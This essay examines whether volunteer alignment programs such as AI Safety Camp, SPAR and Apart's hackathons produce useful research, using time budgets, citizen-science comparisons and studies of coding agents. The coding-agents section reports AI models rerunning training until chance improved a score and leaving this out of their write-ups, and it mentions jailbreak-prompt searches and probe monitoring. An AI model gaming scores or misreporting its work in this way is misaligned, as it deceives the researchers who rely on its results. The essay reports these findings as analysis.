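# Can short volunteer research programs produce valuable alignment work?

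## What the programs are and how they run

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. It ranges from experiments that try to provoke a language model into deceiving its user to mathematical work on what it would mean for an agent to be safe. Salaried staff at AI companies, universities and nonprofit institutes do much of this work.

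Since 2018, people without such a job have also been able to enter the field through *volunteer programs*. These are fixed-length programs in which mostly unpaid, part-time participants do research in teams, usually alongside a degree or other work. Three well-known examples are AI Safety Camp (AISC), SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and the weekend hackathons run by the nonprofit Apart Research.

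People who run, fund and criticise these programs disagree about what they are good for. Some think the teams produce research that the field can use. Others think the research is mostly practice, and judge the programs by how many participants go on to work in alignment. The answer depends a good deal on how each program works, and the programs differ quite a lot.

### AI Safety Camp

Each AI Safety Camp (AISC) project begins with a *project lead*, who proposes it and then works on it with a team. The lead may not be an established researcher. For the January to April 2026 edition, AISC asked leads of research projects for some research experience, such as a year of a PhD, a research internship or an earlier camp. The idea did not have to be original. Anyone who applied by late September got at least one call with an organiser and written comments, then had until 19 October to improve the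 plan before the organisers judged it.

According to AI Safety Camp's timetable, accepted projects went up on the website on 1 November, newcomers could apply to particular teams until 23 November, and project leads had until 21 December to choose among the applicants. The program opened with a weekend on 10 and 11 January. Teams then worked until 19 April, meeting once a week and otherwise setting their own hours, with a closing event planned for the end of April.

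AI Safety Camp required leads to put in at least ten hours a week. It had no money for stipends when applications opened. When it does have money, it says it pays leads $1,500 and team members $1,000, which are token sums for three months.

A lead's job is narrower than a mentor's. Linda Linsefors, then one of AI Safety Camp's organisers, explained in the discussion under the camp's 2024 appeal for funds that the lead suggests a project, writes the plan and runs it. Linsefors thinks this is much easier than mentoring people in general. People disagree about whether teams can do good work under leads who are fairly new themselves.

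AI Safety Camp (AISC) also filters projects lightly. Linsefors described a "lets try everything" approach, under which a project needs a reasonable plan, a plausible account of how it could reduce the risk from AI, and no large downside. The reasoning is that participants are adults and can judge the rest. The 2026 project list is therefore varied. One team set out to find when "probes" fail (simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour), and another to study how AI agents collude in market games. Other projects included a YouTube channel about losing control of AI and a search for local organisers for the protest group Stop AI. Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who coordinates the advocacy projects, estimated that there were about five of them a year in 2024 and 2025, and roughly five times as many other projects. Whether or not this advocacy does good, it should not count for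 or against AISC as a producer of research.

When a program tries everything, its average project is a poor guide to the program's worth. If value is heavy-tailed, with a few results or people accounting for most of it, one very good project could justify an edition in which most of the others produced little. An edition might also have no such project. AI Safety Camp plans to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously for its next edition, which suggests that the organisers also see a drawback in filtering proposals lightly.

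The early AISC camps met in person, and the fourth moved online when the pandemic struck. The program has stayed roughly the same size in recent years. The ninth edition, in 2024, had 130 participants in 26 projects, an average of five per team. The tenth, in 2025, drew 405 applications for 32 projects, so demand evidently doesn't limit the program's size. The eleventh, in 2026, lists at least 27 projects. When budgeting for it, the organisers expected to have 25 projects if they could pay two people to run it and 35 if they could pay three. Recruitment for the twelfth is under way, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists 13 to 29 November 2026 as the period for applying to teams.

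### SPAR

At SPAR, the person with the idea is normally an experienced researcher, called a *mentor*, who supervises a team, usually for a few hours a week. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage PhD student or a scholar at MATS, a full-time fellowship. AISC requires less experience of its leads. Tristan Williams, who led an AISC team, wrote that leading one at SPAR would probably have required more experience.

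For SPAR's spring 2026 round, mentors submitted projects between 5 November and 5 December. From 17 December to 14 January, newcomers, called mentees, browsed the list and applied to as many projects as they liked. Mentors decided what to ask applicants and whom to accept, and could accept nobody. The research ran from 16 February to 16 May, with mentees working 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors 2 to 10, according to SPAR. SPAR handles the administration, requires regular written reports from mentees, and offers grants of up to $30,000 a project for expenses such as computing. The round ends with a Demo Day, an online mini-conference with posters and short talks. Many teams continue their work afterwards.

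Competition for places varies widely between projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in the fall 2025 round had 249 applicants and the least popular had five. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

SPAR began in spring 2023, when the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students borrowed the format and most of the name from a similar program at Stanford. BASIS (2023) reported that 12 researchers offered about a dozen projects and that the program accepted 38 of 96 applicants. The organisers spent little time on the projects once they were running, and later found that this made it harder to see which ones were going off track. The written reports SPAR now requires are an obvious way to address this.

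SPAR has grown quickly since then. In spring 2025, it had more than 160 researchers on over 45 projects (SPAR, 2025). Kairos, which now runs the program, counted 80 projects and 309 mentees that fall. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced more than 130 projects for the following round and said that the standard for mentors had not changed. That round drew about 1,500 applications, and SPAR expected it to be the only one before fall 2026.

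Part of the growth comes from covering more topics, though. In SPAR's breakdown for spring 2026, about 58 projects fall under alignment, evaluations and control, and 18 under mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network. Another 45 or so are on policy and governance, with smaller groups for security, biosecurity, philosophy and the welfare of AI systems. Some projects appear under more than one heading, so the two technical groups contain at most about 76 projects, a little over half the round. The number of alignment projects has therefore grown less than the total.

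### Apart Research's hackathons

Apart Research offers the shortest and most open format. Its hackathons, or "sprints", run from Friday to Sunday, mostly online. Signing up is free, and "no prior experience" is one of the answers on the form. Participants choose a track, work on a question within it, and submit a PDF report with a short abstract by the end of Sunday. They can also include code, slides or a recorded talk. Judges award prizes. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), held on 6 to 8 November, offered $4,000 to the top five entries, and a group meeting in person in Los Angeles competed for another $4,000. The next event is Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), on 11 to 13 December, with $8,000 in cash prizes. Participants will look for ways to distinguish an AI agent acting on its own from one steered by a person.

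Selected teams continue through the Apart Fellowship, with more time and with mentors, so a paper that began at a hackathon may owe more to the months that followed than to the weekend. Few participants become fellows. Apart Research's *About* page lists over 50 sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 submitted projects, but only a little over 100 researchers in the fellowship, or around one for every 87 participants. The page also lists more than 60 publications, but Apart employs research scientists who publish too, so that total is weak evidence of what volunteers can do in three days.

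### Full-time fellowships

Stories about what newcomers have achieved in alignment often come from *full-time fellowships*, which are paid, selective research programs. MATS lasts 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months, and according to cleverhack it pays a stipend of $1,250 a week plus $2,000 a week for computing. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks. The fellows program at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lasts four months, pairs fellows with the company's own researchers and gives them about $15,000 a month for computing. AISC, by comparison, hopes to find up to $1,000 for a whole project. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's program since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship, including the discovery of "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait on to another through unrelated data.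 Because these fellows were paid and worked full-time, their results aren't evidence about volunteers. cleverhack also cites an estimate that the selective full-time programs accept 3 to 10% of applicants, while part-time remote ones accept closer to 20%.

The two kinds are easy to mix up. SPAR (2025) described itself as a "virtual, part-time, volunteer research program", but on its 2026 website it calls itself a research fellowship. People also move between the two kinds. Some AISC participants go on to MATS, and some MATS scholars mentor at SPAR. If an AISC alumnus writes a good paper at MATS, the paper is a result of MATS, and AISC can claim some credit only if the author would otherwise have reached MATS later or not at all.

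### What "valuable" could mean

That last condition separates two things a program might achieve. *Direct output* is the papers, datasets, software and other results that people produce during a program or in immediate follow-up to it. The *recruitment effect* is the later alignment work of people who, without the program, would have entered the field later or not at all. Both are worth comparing with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the program had not run or had turned the person away. The definition of the recruitment effect already includes this comparison, so a list of alumni with jobs in alignment does not measure it.

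The programs say they aim both to develop researchers and to produce useful research. AISC calls itself "part incubator and part talent funnel", and BASIS wrote that a primary goal of university alignment groups is to produce "counterfactual alignment researchers", while hoping for useful results along the way. In the 2024 discussion, Linsefors argued that direct output is a bad measure of AISC because most of the value comes from what participants learn. A critic there objected to counting new researchers, arguing that a few people do most of the good, and wanted to add up the value of alumni's later research instead. Linsefors did not really disagree, but said this would be a lot more work.

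Even for direct output alone, "valuable" can mean three things, and a project can pass one test and fail another.

The plainest evidence that a project was valuable is that someone else uses the result, as when another team builds on its method or a company tests models on its dataset. Acceptance at a conference is weaker evidence, since reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is sound and new, not whether anyone needs it. In 2024, an AISC team worked on how AI developers could meet the EU AI Act's requirement to be open about training data. Marcel Mir, a team member, recalls that the project ended in a submission to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. The team finished something and aimed it at a real user, but one would have to find its proposal in the rules to show that the AI Office wanted it.

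Another test is whether the result was worth the hours spent on it, including those of mentors and organisers. Mentors' hours are probably the ones the field can least spare. A SPAR mentor who gives five hours a week for thirteen weeks spends 65 hours. If that mentor could have got the same result alone in 50, the project was a loss as research, even if it is widely cited, and only the mentees' training can make up for it. Participants' time matters too. Linsefors mentions one who regretted joining AISC after concluding that they would have learned more by spending the same hours elsewhere.

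BASIS hoped that SPAR would enable projects for which researchers had "implementation-ready" ideas but nobody to carry them out. Some of those projects would surely have happened without SPAR, a year later or in another group. This is more likely for projects led by SPAR's more junior mentors, because the program asks them to propose something close to their existing research. AISC's unusual projects are probably less likely to have happened anyway, although work that nobody else would do is sometimes unneeded.

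Evidence of what would have happened without these programs tends to come from participants' own guesses. Ariel Gil, whose organisation AI Standards Lab grew out of an AISC project, thinks that without the camp a full-time job in the field would have come at least a year later and the EU's AI standards would be "a lot weaker". The first estimate is about recruitment and the second is about the work itself, but Gil has reason to be grateful to the camp, which may bias both. Comparing participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected would give better evidence. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, so the difference between the accepted and the rejected can be small. If the narrowly rejected are working in alignment two years later about as often as the participants, the program recruited few people who would not have entered the field anyway.

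## How much research time a part-time team has

Four people who each give 10 hours a week put in as many hours as one full-time worker, or 520 hours over 13 weeks. Those hours have to cover all the team's work, and a lot of that work isn't research.

The split varies from team to team, but plausible figures show the scale. Suppose each member needs 30 hours to learn the topic and the tools before contributing anything. That takes 120 hours and leaves 400. Suppose each member then spends two hours a week on meetings, messages and written updates for the remaining ten weeks, which takes another 80. If one of the four leaves after week six, the team loses a further 56 hours of research. That leaves 264 hours, or 6.6 person-weeks, about half of the original 520 hours. The team also has to write up its results and prepare a final talk in that time.

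The same assumptions give very different results at 5 and 20 hours a week, the two ends of the range that SPAR allows:

| Hours per person per week | Total hours | Learning | Meetings and updates | Lost when one member leaves | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 260 | 120 | 56 | 21 | 63 (1.6 person-weeks) |
| 10 | 520 | 120 | 80 | 56 | 264 (6.6 person-weeks) |
| 20 | 1,040 | 120 | 92 | 126 | 702 (17.6 person-weeks) |

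Working four times the hours gives about eleven times the research time, because learning and meetings take roughly as long however little someone works. For the same reason, a part-time team gets less research time than a full-time fellow from the same total hours. One person who works 520 hours (40 a week for 13 weeks), with the same 30 hours of learning and two hours of meetings a week, has about 465 hours left for research. A four-person team that works 520 hours between them has 320, even if nobody quits.

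The estimate of learning time matters most, and it is a guess. A mentor who hands over a detailed plan and working code might get a newcomer started in less than 30 hours. Someone new to a theoretical subject could easily need 60, which would leave the ten-hour team with only 168 hours. Losing some of the lead's time can also be worse than losing a member. In AI Safety Camp's 2023 edition, the lead of an 11-person project on using language models to help people think fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. The team split into six smaller projects and carried on.

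### A dispute about one project

Another AISC project from 2023 shows how much the judgment of a project can depend on the hours its team had. Jeremy Gillen led a team of five working on soft optimisation, the idea that an AI system might be safer if it pursued its goal less hard than it could. They set out to study variations on the quantilizer, an algorithm that picks at random from the best few per cent of possible actions instead of always taking the top one. By their own account, they ended up spending most of their time on the foundations and philosophy of agents, and they published a post on the theory.

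In the 2024 discussion of AISC's funding, a critic compared that post with one of their own, which had taken nine person-weeks and they considered not quite good enough to publish. The critic thought the team had produced slightly less, of slightly lower quality, in 24 person-weeks. That figure assumed four people working half-time for 12 weeks and left out some of Gillen's time. A team member who had spent about 10 hours a week on the project replied that 12 to 15 person-weeks was closer.

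Almost all of the disagreement is about whether "part-time" means 10 or 20 hours a week. At 10 hours, four people working for 12 weeks contribute 12 full-time person-weeks and five contribute 15, which is the range the member gave. Neither the member nor the critic used time records, but the lower figure is more credible because the member was there and the critic was not.

At 24 person-weeks, the team looks less than half as productive as the critic, who spent nine. At 15, the gap is much smaller, and the team member added that they were beginners who spent much of the time learning. If each of the five needed 30 hours to learn and two hours a week for meetings, the team had nine person-weeks left for research, the same as the critic. That comparison favors the team, because the critic's nine weeks presumably included some learning and discussion too. Someone who only wants the research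 should still count all 12 to 15 person-weeks, since the team could not have produced the result without the learning. Someone who also values the training could reasonably count part of that time as training instead.

### Who does the work

These calculations assume that everyone on a team works equally hard, but volunteers in open projects differ widely in how much they work. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) covers seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers do small research tasks such as classifying images of galaxies or copying out old ships' logbooks. It uses daily records of how long every participant worked and how many items they completed during each project's first 180 days. The records cover 100,386 participants and about 130,000 hours of work.

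In the Zooniverse projects, the busiest tenth of participants did 79% of the work on average, ranging from 71% to 88% depending on the project. About 73% of participants took part on only one day, and they did 15% of the work. The Gini coefficient measures this kind of inequality, and is 0 if everyone contributes the same amount and close to 1 if one person does everything. The Zooniverse projects averaged 0.85. Earlier studies had found 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and at least 0.92 for Wikipedia.

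Talent explains little of this *contribution skew*. The busiest tenth of volunteers did more mainly because they worked for longer. They took only 14% less time per item than everyone else, and they generally had no such advantage on their first day. Even committed volunteers came back less often over time. Among those who worked on at least seven days, the average gap between visits grew from about five days at the start to about eight by the seventh visit.

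Work should be spread much more evenly in volunteer research programs than on Zooniverse, where the busiest tenth of volunteers did 79% of the work. A Zooniverse visitor can leave after a few minutes without letting anyone down, whereas a participant in AISC or SPAR has applied, been chosen over others, and joined a small team that will notice an absence. A split as uneven as Zooniverse's would also require most participants to have nearly dropped out. AISC's 2024 edition had 130 participants, so the busiest tenth was 13 people. Even if all 13 had worked 40 hours a week, they could have done 79% of the work only if the other 117 averaged little more than one hour a week each.

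Milder skew is still likely, and the fixed time overhead makes it worse. If a team's members work 20, 10, 7 and 3 hours a week (again 40 in total) and nobody leaves, then on the earlier assumptions the busiest member does 207 hours of research and the least active does three. The busiest member works half the team's hours but does 62% of its research. The team does 334 hours of research in total, slightly more than the 320 an equal team would do, but the project depends heavily on one volunteer, who may have less time during exams in April.

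Results can also be more skewed than hours. Sauermann and Franzoni cite the online games Foldit and Phylo, in which volunteers work on protein structures and align genetic sequences. A very small number of players made most of the improvements in score. Contributions were also lopsided in Polymath, where mathematicians worked together online on hard problems. An alignment project is more like these than like sorting pictures, so a team might work fairly equal hours and still get its only useful idea from one member. The programs could find out how common this is by asking each team, at the end, who did what and for how long. SPAR could add this question to its mentees' reports.

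### What happens after the deadline

With only six or seven person-weeks for research, many teams will end a program with half-finished work, and its value will depend largely on whether they continue. Most of the 14 teams in AISC's 2023 camp were still working on their projects when it ended, but research on hackathons gives some reason to doubt that teams keep going for long.

*What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) tracked changes to the code of 592 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The projects came from 73 hackathons held in April and May 2018. About 35% had at least one change after the event. The share still being changed fell to 17% by the sixth day and to under 4% after five months, although 54% of the teams had written down concrete plans to continue.

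A larger study, summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021), found much the same. It analysed 11,889 projects from American student hackathons in 2018 and 2019. Participants made about 77% of changes within the first week, and only 7% of projects had any activity six months after the event.

Nolte and colleagues found that preparing code beforehand and winning one of a small number of prizes were associated with a project continuing for the first few days. Lasting for months was associated with a mix of skills on the team, skills that suited the project's technology, and plans to win users or funding. A burst of intense work just after the event was associated with a lower chance of survival. These are correlations, so they don't show that assembling more varied teams would make projects last longer, but it would be easy for an organiser to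 try.

A project can also continue without the people who started it. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes a case study of five teams at a 2017 Microsoft hackathon. It found that 70% of participants wanted to continue. Two of the five projects were due to go ahead under new teams that included none of the original members, though one group leader was trying to stay involved. Those projects needed a fit with an existing product, evidence of demand, resources, and somebody to promote them inside the company.

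The 4% figure doesn't apply directly to alignment research, because most hackathon teams build a prototype, which is useless if nobody develops it, whereas a research report can be complete when the team submits it. People who have spent three months on a question probably also have more reason to finish than people who have spent a weekend on one. The figures are most relevant to Apart Research's sprints, which are so short that participants must rely largely on what they already know. Apart's fellowship for selected teams seems sensible, since hackathon teams rarely continue on their own. For the three-month programs, the clearest lesson is that a team's plans at the closing event are poor evidence of what it will finish.

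### What coding agents change

All of these calculations treat the value of an hour of work as fixed, which is no longer safe to assume. A *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and runs code and experiments with little human help, can now do much of the work a newcomer used to spend the spring on.

How much time this saves depends on what else a project needs. Suppose the ten-hour team spends half of its 264 hours writing code and running experiments, and the other half choosing the question, designing the experiments and interpreting the results. If agents cut the first half by three quarters, the same project takes 165 hours. If agents did all of the coding and experiments without using any of the team's time, the project would still take 132 hours, so agents that do only this work can at most double what the team gets done. To do better, the team would need agents that can also take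 over some of the thinking, and three studies from 2026 disagree about how well agents do that.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models choose experiments. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent (the same one in every run) wrote and ran the code and reported back, and the model then decided what to do next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

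Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the human standard, which means roughly that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. That estimate is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and their final scores about every 15 months. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

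A model beat people from leading AI companies and universities at designing experiments, for less than a third of the $1,000 that AISC hopes to find for a volunteer team's project. This is surprising because designing experiments was supposed to be part of the thinking that agents couldn't do.

However, the model was given a problem someone else had chosen and a quick, reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring from four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

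Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They took the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, one about language models' personas and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

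The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

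The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents' first ideas were similar to the authors', but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but neither paper came close to being accepted. A repeat of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same failings.

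The third study shows that agents can do badly even when they have a score to measure their progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of computing to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

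The results differ partly because each study compared the models with different human work. In *TasteVal*, the experts had the same 40 hours of computing as the models, and nobody had to invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new ideas in the experts' submissions or in the 540 model submissions they classified. Epoch compared models with a published innovation, which is much harder to match. The studies also used different models. Opus 4.8, which failed to write an acceptable paper for Kirgis and colleagues, scored 0.84 in *TasteVal*, slightly below the experts, so a newer model might well do better on those questions. But newer models also fell short of the human method in Epoch's test, even though their training data probably included it.

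The studies also differ on whether agents report their work honestly, which matters a lot to a team with few hours for checking. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Owen and Bye report that both of Epoch's original models reran nearly identical training until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned this, and Sol's left it out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the work carefully.

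AI companies haven't handed these decisions to AI agents either. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), agents at these companies write code and run experiments, and on some projects propose their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

If a project has a fixed problem and a clear score, a mentor may be able to have an AI agent do it for a few hundred dollars, without recruiting anyone. This weakens one of the original arguments for SPAR, that researchers had ideas ready to implement and nobody to implement them. More open-ended projects still need people, but mostly for the kind of judgement that newcomers have little of and that takes up a mentor's time.

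Beginners can still do some of the checking. Repeating an experiment several times to see how much the score varies takes patience and computing time more than experience, and it would have exposed the false gains in Epoch's test. If a team uses the hours it saves on coding to repeat its experiments, it will produce fewer results, but other researchers will have more reason to trust them.

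## Citizen science: tasks that can be split and checked

In citizen science, members of the public collect observations or sort data for scientists. Most volunteers have no scientific training, and most on Zooniverse take part for only one day, but scientists still use some of the results.

Successful citizen science projects mostly hand out *modular tasks*, which people can do and check with little knowledge of the rest of the project. Several volunteers do each task separately, and the organisers combine their answers and check some of them against known answers. One person's mistake then does little harm because other people's answers outweigh it.

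### How Galaxy Zoo works

Astronomers sort galaxies by shape, mainly into spirals and smoother, rounder ellipticals. Software can sort them by colour, since spirals tend to be bluer, but colour depends on how recently a galaxy has formed stars, which is one of the things astronomers want to compare between the shapes. People therefore have to sort the galaxies by eye. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly 900,000 galaxies, far more than a team of astronomers could inspect, so Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) asked the public to classify them in *Galaxy Zoo*.

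Each volunteer read a short tutorial and then classified 15 galaxies whose types the team had already determined. Anyone who got at least 12 right could start. The website showed one random galaxy at a time, with six buttons: clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, elliptical, merger, and "star or don't know". Volunteers didn't have to learn the finer types of spiral that astronomers use. About 100,000 people took part, and each galaxy got 38 votes on average.

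The team then threw out every vote from 36 users who had classified the same galaxies over and over, perhaps with an automatic script. If anyone else had classified a galaxy twice, the team counted only their first answer. This cleaning removed about 4% of the data.

The team then gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with others. Everyone started with a weight of 1. The team added up the votes for each galaxy, adjusted each volunteer's weight according to how popular their answers were, and repeated both steps until the weights stopped changing. Hardly any galaxies changed type, but more galaxies reached the level of agreement the team required.

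The catalogues required a high level of agreement among volunteers. A galaxy went into the "clean" catalogue if it had more than ten votes and at least 80% of the weighted vote went to one type. The "superclean" catalogue raised the 80% to 95%. If all spirals count as one type, about 319,000 galaxies were clean and 64,000 were superclean, or 36% and 7% of the total. Most galaxies met neither standard, but astronomers could see which ones did and choose a catalogue strict enough for their purpose.

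### Why voting works, and when it fails

Suppose five volunteers classify a galaxy, and each of them has an 80% chance of being right, whatever the others answer. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- All five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8%.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41.0%.
- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%.

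Together that makes about 94%. With eleven volunteers it would be almost 99%.

The calculation assumes that volunteers make their mistakes independently, and often they don't. Suppose a tenth of the galaxies are so faint that their spiral arms barely show, and each volunteer gets only 20% of these right. If they get about 87% of the others right, they are still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority of five is now right only 89% of the time, and adding volunteers can't raise this above 90%, because a larger crowd is even more likely to get the faint galaxies wrong. In the worst case, everyone misclassifies the same fifth of the galaxies, and adding volunteers doesn't improve accuracy at all.

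Galaxy Zoo's volunteers shared some errors. They tended to call faint or small galaxies elliptical, because they couldn't see any arms. They also chose "anticlockwise" too often. Giving more weight to volunteers who agree with the majority doesn't correct these errors and can make them worse, because it gives more weight to people who make the common mistake.

Lintott and colleagues tested for such biases by showing volunteers altered pictures. Some were mirror images, which turn a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so volunteers with no preference for either direction would have swapped their answers too. Others were in black and white, in case people were using colour as a clue. The average vote for "elliptical" rose only from 55% to 56%, a change small enough to ignore for most purposes. Tests like these are easy to run, but someone has to suspect a particular bias before they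 can design one.

### Quality and use

Lintott and colleagues compared their clean catalogue with three that professionals had made. In the largest comparison, the professionals had classified 10,868 of the galaxies as elliptical, and the volunteers agreed on all but ten. The volunteers also called 1,676 galaxies elliptical that the professionals had not. Many of these probably had a visible disk, which makes astronomers reluctant to call a galaxy elliptical, but the tutorial never mentioned disks. More votes would not have fixed this fault in the instructions.

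In another comparison, the volunteers and a professional agreed on the direction of 99.6% of spirals. The team re-examined the ten galaxies where they differed and found that the professional was wrong each time. He had classified his galaxies alone, so nobody else could catch his mistakes.

These comparisons leave out the galaxies on which volunteers disagreed. The largest professional study had covered 48,023 galaxies, and only 19,649 of them were in the clean catalogue. The comparisons therefore show that professionals usually agree with volunteers when the volunteers strongly agree with each other, but not that volunteers can classify any galaxy as well as an astronomer can.

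Astronomers wanted the results. *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) included Galaxy Zoo's classifications of 667,945 galaxies alongside the survey's own measurements. In *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013), Willett, Lintott and colleagues published more than 16 million classifications of finer features in 304,122 galaxies.

Many projects contribute much less to published research. *Global change and local solutions* (Theobald et al., 2015) surveyed 388 citizen science projects on biodiversity and found that only 12% had supplied data for peer-reviewed papers. About a third had standardised, verifiable data available online, so poor data can't fully explain the low rate. Some projects exist mainly to teach people or to monitor a local wood or river, and shouldn't count as failures. Still, volunteers can produce good data that no scientist ever uses. Galaxy Zoo had an advantage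 because the astronomers who ran it already needed the catalogue.

### Foldit and the use of a score

Sorting galaxies takes no original ideas, but Foldit, an online game in which players fold and design proteins, is much more demanding. The biochemist David Baker recalled in an interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, that his group had been using volunteers' home computers to predict how proteins fold, with a screensaver to show the progress. Some volunteers wrote in to complain that the computer was doing a poor job and that they could do better, and Foldit gave them a way to try.

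Foldit gives each protein design a score based largely on its estimated energy, since proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. Players can make a change, see at once whether the score goes up, and try again without needing an expert to look at every attempt. A vote would be useless here because every player's design is different and one good design is enough.

In 2019, Koepnick and colleagues reported on entirely new proteins designed by Foldit players. According to a later review, *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, players started from a fully extended chain and produced more than ten million models. The developers made 146 of the top designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded properly. The developers determined the structures of four of these by experiment, and all four closely matched the players' models.

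A success rate of 38% is impressive for amateurs, but 90 of the best designs still failed. The score was good enough to help narrow millions of models down to a number that a laboratory could test, but only laboratory tests could show which ones worked. Other scientists have since used the results. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* includes 70 of the Foldit designs in its data for testing newer design software.

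*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest to work out a protein's structure from X-ray data. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure, beating trained crystallographers, undergraduates and automatic software. The contest involved only one protein, so it doesn't prove that players are generally better, but it suggests that a good scoring system can make up for a lot of missing training.

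When the score is less reliable, experts have to do more of the work. In *Drugit*, a version of Foldit for designing drug molecules, players suggested several thousand molecules over ten rounds. Computers screened them, and then a panel of experts reviewed them by hand. Chemists made and tested a selection, and the team confirmed that one molecule attached to its target as its player had intended. This shows that the approach can work, but it took far more expert time per success than designing proteins did.

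### Which alignment tasks are like this

Marking transcripts in which an AI model is dishonest resembles sorting galaxies, in that the work is easy to split up and several people can read each transcript. But a lie that fools one reader will probably fool the others, so votes would be least reliable for the most important transcripts. Organisers could reduce the problem by mixing in transcripts from models deliberately trained to lie, which would give them some known answers.

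Searching for prompts that get past a model's safeguards is more like Foldit. Thousands of people can try, one success is enough, and it usually takes only a minute to see whether a prompt has worked.

Writing *evaluations* is also easy to divide among people, because each one is a separate piece of work. An evaluation is a standard test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, with a set of problems and a way to score the answers. Two projects have asked large numbers of outsiders to write evaluations.

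### Inspect Evals

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a free collection of evaluations that run on it, which the institute built with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection launched in November 2024 with a few dozen evaluations and grew to over 70 by July 2025 and over 90 by that September.

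*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a repository for which volunteers wrote many of the evaluations. In five-week programs, one project manager supervised five to ten volunteer engineers, each of whom rewrote an evaluation that researchers had already published so that it would run on Inspect.

After a week of introduction, each volunteer wrote a plan for an evaluation, covering what it would include, how it would score answers, and how to tell whether it worked. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began and the draft code afterwards. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's evaluations on part of the data. Automatic tests checked for basic faults, and people read the records of test runs to make sure that the problems were solvable and that a model couldn't cheat.

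The original researchers had usually published scores for particular models, so the most useful check was for a volunteer to run one of those models on the new version and see whether its score was within 5% of the published one. If it wasn't, someone had to find out why. Abbas and colleagues say such mismatches were fairly common, because researchers tend to leave out details such as the model's exact settings.

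This check is weaker when money is short. Evaluations cost money to run, so volunteers often used a random sample, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the problems. Suppose a model would score 70% on the whole evaluation, and a volunteer tests it on 100 problems. Even if the new version has no errors, the result will differ from 70% by more than five percentage points about one time in five, by chance. An incorrect version can also pass by chance. With 1,000 problems, chance would almost never cause a difference that large.

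The check also can't detect faults in the original. If a published evaluation contains wrong answers or a loophole that lets models score points without solving the tasks, an exact copy will reproduce the published score and pass. This is another shared error, like the one caused by the tutorial that left out disks.

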